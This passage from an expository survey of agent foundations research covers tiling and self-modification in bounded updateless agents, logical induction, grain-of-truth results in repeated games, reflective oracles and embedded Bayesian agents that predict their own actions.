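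A follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops the assumptions that only certain actions modify the agent and that these actions always work. Instead, the agent assigns every action some probability of disrupting the agent's computation. In *Understanding Trust Project Update*, Demski calls this an incremental improvement.

### A limited agent has a poor prior

An updateless agent that relies on a logical inductor has a poor prior, because the inductor's early prices can be arbitrary. Demski and colleagues therefore want the agent to act as if it had updated on later thinking whenever that is advantageous.

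A version of counterfactual mugging illustrates the idea. If the coin lands heads, the agent can pay $10. If it lands tails, the agent receives $100 if it would have paid on heads. The coin is biased, with every bias equally likely, and the agent watches some demonstration flips first.

Suppose all ten demonstration flips land heads, which makes the chance of heads on the next flip 11/12. What the agent should do depends on how the predictor reasons:

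- If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing these ten heads, the agent should refuse. A policy of paying in this situation would cost $9.17 on average and bring in only $8.33. The agent should pay only when the chance of heads is below 10/11.
- The predictor might instead pay out with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, averaged over all the demonstrations it could have seen. The agent should then pay whatever it saw. Each percentage point added to that overall chance brings in 50 cents on average, because the coin lands tails half the time across all biases, and it costs at most 10 cents.

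So UDT uses the demonstration flips exactly when the predictor does. More generally, the expected utility of a choice φ is a sum over the possible observations o:

E(u | φ) = Σ p(o | φ) E(u | φ, o).

If φ hardly changes the probabilities or the utility after other observations, only the term for the agent's actual observation matters, and UDT acts as if it had updated. A comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* similarly describes learning as reacting to new information the way one's past self would want.

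Updateless reasoning is harder to apply to the results of calculations, because it is unclear what counts as an observation. An agent's beliefs change as it thinks, even when it sees nothing new. Demski and colleagues propose treating the agent's entire list of probabilities as the observation, so that a policy assigns an action to each possible state of belief. But a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences on any day. A sentence listing all those probabilities is far longer than any sentence the inductor has considered, so it has no probability that day.

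Sam Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian logical induction addresses this problem of size. It keeps a logical inductor's prices for short sentences, apart from some rounding, and adds rules for long ones. If the agent assumes that tomorrow's price list will be Q, its probability for any sentence must equal that sentence's price in Q. Today's price for a sentence must also equal the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if tomorrow's price is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, today's price must be 0.6. Each day's change in prices is then a Bayesian update on learning the new list. However, the rules also allow an agent to be certain that its prices will never change, even though it then gives probability 0 to every change that occurs.

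A UDT agent must also estimate what would follow if it took a certain action in a given state of belief. Demski and colleagues conjecture that it would help to also require that the expected value of a sum equal the sum of the expected values, and that belief in a general claim carry over to its instances, even very long ones. They have not proved a tiling theorem for such an agent. Demski and Martín Soto earlier produced a version of UDT for limited agents, but Demski and colleagues do not consider it a very good one.

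### Letting the estimate err

An unsigned and undated draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, directly weakens the assumption of faith in joint argmax by letting the agent's estimate in line 4 of the proof fall short of the best pair's value by up to ε. The other lines do not enlarge this error, so the agent expects to gain at most ε by modifying itself. The robot's estimate falls short by 1.2, which is exactly what it expects to gain by rewiring itself.

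The draft then has the agent face the same two decisions in every round. The agent learns as a bounded rational inductive agent, which tests promises of reward by acting on them, and its average loss per round from missing the best pair of choices approaches 0. The robot's best pair is worth 4 more than the next best, so if its average loss were 0.02, it would miss the best pair in at most one round in 200. The agent can also be wrong about which action its rule will select, and the draft gives conditions under which the average of those errors also approaches 0.

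A low average error is a weak guarantee when a modification is permanent. Suppose the error were 1.2 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0 in all others. Over a million rounds the error would average only 0.0012, but the robot could still want to rewire itself in 1,000 of those rounds.

The draft keeps limited self-modification and fine-grained fairness throughout. Its main result also assumes that:

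- the action with the highest true value never modifies the agent
- one present action is better than the others whatever the agent does at the other observation
- the agent's choice at one observation carries no information about its choice at the other, which the draft calls branch independence.

Assuming that the action with the highest true value is never a self-modification comes close to assuming the conclusion, because all that remains to be proved is that the agent's estimates approach the true values. The robot also fails the requirement that one present action always be better, because timber is better for building and paint is better for decorating.

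A variant drops branch independence and requires only that the action the agent actually takes now be the best one regardless of what it does at the other observation. The agent can check this condition itself, but it may end up with a policy that is not the best overall.

Another variant replaces all three assumptions with a commitment to explore. The agent tries every pair of actions infinitely often, but in a shrinking share of rounds. It can learn the value of an irreversible modification without carrying it out, because by fairness it can try the harmless twin and the forced action instead. The variant requires average payoffs to stay the same over time, and it does not work for an agent that acts only once.

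In these repeated rounds, the agent picks both actions as a pair from its table of learned values. This keeps the robot from getting stuck, but in much the same way as UDT 1.1, by settling both decisions in one calculation. *Tiling Without Omniscience* also assumes that the agent keeps using the same system of probabilities after a modification. It leaves open what happens when a successor has its own system, as a newly built program might.

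## Can agents of equal power predict one another?

To predict a program by running it, an agent needs more computing power than the program uses, and two agents cannot each have more than the other. But if they meet many times, they can learn from each other's moves. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of strategies its opponent might be using and assigns each a probability. After every round, it raises the probabilities of the strategies that made the opponent's move likely and lowers the others. It then plays whatever does best on average under these probabilities.

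Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that such learners can end up predicting each other. In their model, a game repeats forever and every player knows its own payoffs. The proof requires each player to give some positive probability, however small, to the strategy its opponent is actually using, a condition Kalai and Lehrer call a grain of truth. The players' predictions then become accurate, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only its own strategy. If an opponent acts at random, a player can learn the probabilities of its moves but not which move will come next.

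This condition is hard to meet because the opponent is also learning. The opponent plays a best response to its own beliefs, so each player's list has to include best responses to beliefs about such lists. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that contains a best response to any beliefs about which of them the opponent is using. Each strategy cooperates until a certain round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, then defects forever. One of them never defects first. A player's best response is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and to defect from then on.

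Adding tit for tat breaks this property. A player that has defected may now want to try cooperating again, in case its opponent is playing tit for tat, but no strategy in the enlarged set defects first and later returns to cooperation.

### Why best responses fall outside the set

A player cannot avoid the problem by considering every possible strategy. Whatever method the player uses to predict a choice between heads and tails, a contrarian strategy can play a side to which the method gives a probability of at most 1/2, so the prediction is off by at least 1/2 in every round.

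Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, shows that when players consider a smaller set of strategies, their best responses can fall outside it. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins if the choices are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both toss fair coins. Suppose each player thinks the other always plays heads, always plays tails, or tosses a fair coin every round. None of these three strategies is a best response to these beliefs, because a player who notices that the opponent always plays heads should take advantage of it.

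Suppose both players start with heads. The matcher expects more heads, so it keeps playing heads. The mismatcher also expects more heads, so it switches permanently to tails. The matcher now loses every round. It has seen the mismatcher play both heads and tails, so the only strategy left on its list is the fair coin. Against a fair coin, heads and tails are equally good, so the matcher has no reason to change.

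Nachbar proves that this conflict arises for any set of strategies that is neutral, which means that the set:

- does not depend on the payoffs
- treats the players alike, and does not depend on the names of the actions
- still contains a strategy after a trivial change, such as playing tails wherever it would have played heads
- does not shrink for a player who gets more actions
- contains, for every random strategy, a deterministic one that only takes actions the random one might take.

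The usual limits on a strategy's memory or complexity produce neutral sets. Suppose neither player has a weakly dominant action, one that is never worse than any other, and both care little enough about later rounds. Then no beliefs allow both players to predict every strategy in a neutral set and also find a best response within it. In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, this holds however much they care about later rounds. The Prisoner's Dilemma is an exception because defecting is dominant.

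The proof starts from any deterministic strategy s in the set. By neutrality, the set also contains an opposing strategy against which s takes the wrong action in every round. A player who could learn to predict that opponent would do better to abandon s, so s is not a best response. Randomising does not help, because a random strategy is a best response only if every deterministic strategy it mixes is one too. Adding more complicated strategies to the set also makes the best response more complicated. Nachbar concludes only that prediction may fail.

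Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, prove a stronger result that covers any beliefs and any way of learning from the opponent's moves. They start with a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives every action some probability. Before play begins, they add to each payoff a small random amount drawn from a continuous range. Each player knows only its own payoffs. If the random amounts are small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to equilibrium.

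The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. Such a player randomises only if its two actions have exactly the same expected payoff, given its prediction of the other player's action. Only finitely many histories are possible by any given round, so the player has only finitely many possible predictions. If the payoffs are drawn at random, the probability that they balance exactly for any of these predictions is zero. Both players therefore choose a definite action. They cannot both predict well, because the one about to lose would foresee this and switch.

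In the abstract of the published version, Foster and Young claim only that predictions are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time". An outside observer might see heads and tails occur in equilibrium proportions even though the players fail to predict each other.

### An oracle that can answer at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, give all the programs access to an idealised device. A program can ask it, "Does program M cooperate with probability above p?", where p is any fraction from 0 to 1. M may consult the same oracle. If M always halts and either cooperates or defects, a reflective oracle follows these rules:

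- If M cooperates with probability above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If M cooperates with probability below p, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

The contrarian can ask the oracle whether its own probability of cooperating is above 1/2, then defect if the answer is yes and cooperate if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, the contrarian cooperates with probability 1 − r.

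1. If 1 − r were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes. Then r would be 1 and the contrarian would never cooperate, which is a contradiction.
2. If 1 − r were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer no. Then r would be 0 and the contrarian would always cooperate, which is also a contradiction.
3. So 1 − r is exactly 1/2. The oracle answers yes half the time, and the contrarian cooperates half the time.

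If the contrarian asks about 0.3 instead of 1/2, then by the same argument the oracle must answer yes 70% of the time, and the contrarian cooperates 30% of the time. In both cases, the oracle does not reveal what the contrarian will do on a particular run.

A program can work out M's probability of cooperating without running M by asking the oracle about different values of p. Ten questions narrow the probability to a range of less than 0.001. Fallenstein and colleagues extend the definition to programs that may never halt. If M cooperates with probability 0.3, defects with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle must answer yes for p below 0.3 and no for p above 0.5, but may give either answer in between. Leike and colleagues prove that no single program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle.

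Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists. Its answers affect how programs behave, and that behaviour determines which answers are correct, so the proof uses a general form of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that some set of answers is consistent with the behaviour it produces.

### From the oracle to Nash equilibrium

An agent with two actions can choose between them with one question. Suppose the actions are heads and tails, and all payoffs are between 0 and 1. The agent considers a program E that outputs "heads" with probability

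(value of heads − value of tails + 1) / 2.

The probability that E outputs "heads" is above 1/2 exactly when heads is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, and plays heads if the answer is yes.

In matching pennies, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. Suppose the matcher plays heads with probability p and the mismatcher plays heads with probability q. Heads is then worth q to the matcher and tails is worth 1 − q, so the matcher's program E outputs "heads" with probability q. The mismatcher's program outputs "heads" with probability 1 − p.

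1. If q were above 1/2, the matcher would always play heads. The mismatcher would then always play tails, making q equal to 0.
2. If q were below 1/2, the matcher would always play tails. The mismatcher would then always play heads, making q equal to 1.
3. So q is 1/2. The mismatcher randomises only if 1 − p is also 1/2, so p is 1/2 as well.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium in a one-shot game if and only if the oracle follows its rules for the questions they ask. They also prove that every Nash equilibrium has an oracle that produces it.

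In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, so two of these agents, which follow causal decision theory, defect even if they are copies of each other. Accurate mutual prediction is therefore not enough for cooperation.

### A set that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues use one fixed reflective oracle to solve the grain-of-truth problem. Their set contains every policy that a program can compute with access to that oracle, including every policy an ordinary program can compute. It contains its own best responses for two reasons:

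- **A Bayesian mixture of the whole set is also in the set.** Some programs never halt, but the oracle fills in the missing probabilities, so a program can average over all of them without getting stuck.
- **The best response to anything in the set is also in the set.** A program can estimate the value of each action as precisely as it likes, but it may be unable to tell whether two values are exactly equal. It asks the oracle to compare them. If they are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then either action is optimal.

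Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) explain in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* why the impossibility results do not apply. Nachbar's theorem requires every random strategy to have a deterministic counterpart in the set, but one policy has none. This policy goes through a list of all programs and, in round t, uses the oracle to find which action the t-th program is more likely to take, then does the opposite. Any deterministic policy in the set is somewhere on the list. If it is the 50th program, the two policies act differently in round 50, so it cannot be the counterpart.

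Foster and Young's result relies on payoffs drawn from a continuous range. Almost all real numbers are uncomputable, so with probability 1 these payoffs fall outside the games Wyeth and colleagues consider. In those games, the oracle's unconstrained answers about programs that never halt can make the expected payoffs of two actions exactly equal, which allows a rational player to randomise.

### What the players learn

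The 2016 paper suggested that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to this set, but did not prove it. Wyeth and colleagues prove it for computable repeated games that all the players know. Bayesian players whose beliefs cover the whole set eventually play as if they were in an approximate Nash equilibrium, to any desired accuracy. In matching pennies, very impatient players end up choosing heads close to half the time, although Bayesian reasoning does not require a player to randomise.

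Players who do not know the game can fail to learn even with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in which the matcher repeats "heads, heads, tails" while the mismatcher always plays heads, so the matcher wins two rounds in three. Each thinks that breaking its pattern would very probably bring a reward of 0 forever, so neither tries anything else or finds out that it could win every round.

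Thompson sampling avoids this problem. Each player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, plays the best strategy for that hypothesis for a while, then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players do this in any computable game, the chance that a given player's strategy is within any fixed margin of a best response approaches 1. The guarantee does not cover situations that never arise, because the players have no chance to learn about them.

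No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues give an algorithm that approximates one. At stage k, it makes a table that gives each of the first k questions on a list a probability of "yes" that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs the programs named in those questions for k steps to check that their behaviour does not contradict the table. It then searches for a table that extends this one to stage k + 1, and backtracks if there is none.

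Each entry converges to the answer of a true reflective oracle, so the oracle is limit-computable. But we can't in general tell how close an entry is at any given stage. The search is also too large to be practical, since the first ten questions alone have about 10³⁰ possible tables.

### Agents that predict their own actions

A Bayesian learner normally treats its own policy as separate from the world it is learning about. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) instead study embedded Bayesian agents, whose hypotheses describe whole universes that include the agent itself, so each agent predicts its own actions along with everything else. An agent's action can then be evidence about what a similar agent will do, so it chooses by evidential decision theory.

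Suppose the agent thinks that, whichever action it takes in the Prisoner's Dilemma, its opponent will do the same with probability c. With the payoffs used earlier, its expected payoffs are:

- cooperate: 2c − (1 − c) = 3c − 1
- defect: 3(1 − c) = 3 − 3c.

Cooperating is better if c is above 2/3. An exact copy has c = 1, so the agent expects 2 from cooperating and 0 from defecting. An ordinary learner gives its opponent the same probability of cooperating whichever action it considers, so it always finds defecting better by 1. A causal decision theorist would call the embedded agent's cooperation a mistake, because the agent's action does not cause the copy to cooperate.

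Unlike FairBot, an embedded agent does not need its opponent's source code. Meulemans and colleagues give it a prior that favours universes with short descriptions. A universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs, so the prior already links the agent's policy to other agents' policies. They prove that this link always exists, but it may be weak.

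For example, suppose the agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe and a second copy adds only 20. A universe with the copy has a prior weight of about 2⁻¹⁰²⁰, and one with a particular unrelated program of the same length about 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. But there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such programs, so together they outweigh the copy by about a million to one. If an unrelated program matches the agent's action half the time, each match halves those odds. After 20 matches in a row, the agent gives the copy a probability of about 1/2. This makes c about 3/4, which is enough for the agent to cooperate in a one-shot game.

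Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it. Those beliefs can still be wrong about the consequences of actions the agent never takes. In a one-shot game, an agent that wrongly thinks its opponent is a copy may cooperate and get −1, with no later round in which to correct the mistake. Meulemans and colleagues again use reflective oracles to give the agents a grain of truth for all computable universes.

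### Which oracle?

Many different reflective oracles exist, and the outcome of a game can depend on which one the agents use. The game of chicken described earlier has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, each driver swerves 80% of the time, so they crash 4% of the time. Any of the three can result, depending on the oracle, and the definition of a reflective oracle gives no reason to expect one over another.

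The agents must also share the oracle. Suppose each driver has a separate oracle but assumes the other driver shares it. If each oracle's answers favour its own driver, both go straight and crash. The drivers could agree beforehand to approximate the same oracle, but this is much like the agreement on an exact text that CliqueBot requires.

Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players share an oracle. The assumption is more reasonable for an agent predicting itself, which can use one oracle for its beliefs about both its own actions and the world. They also suggest, more speculatively, that members of a common culture might share something like an oracle.
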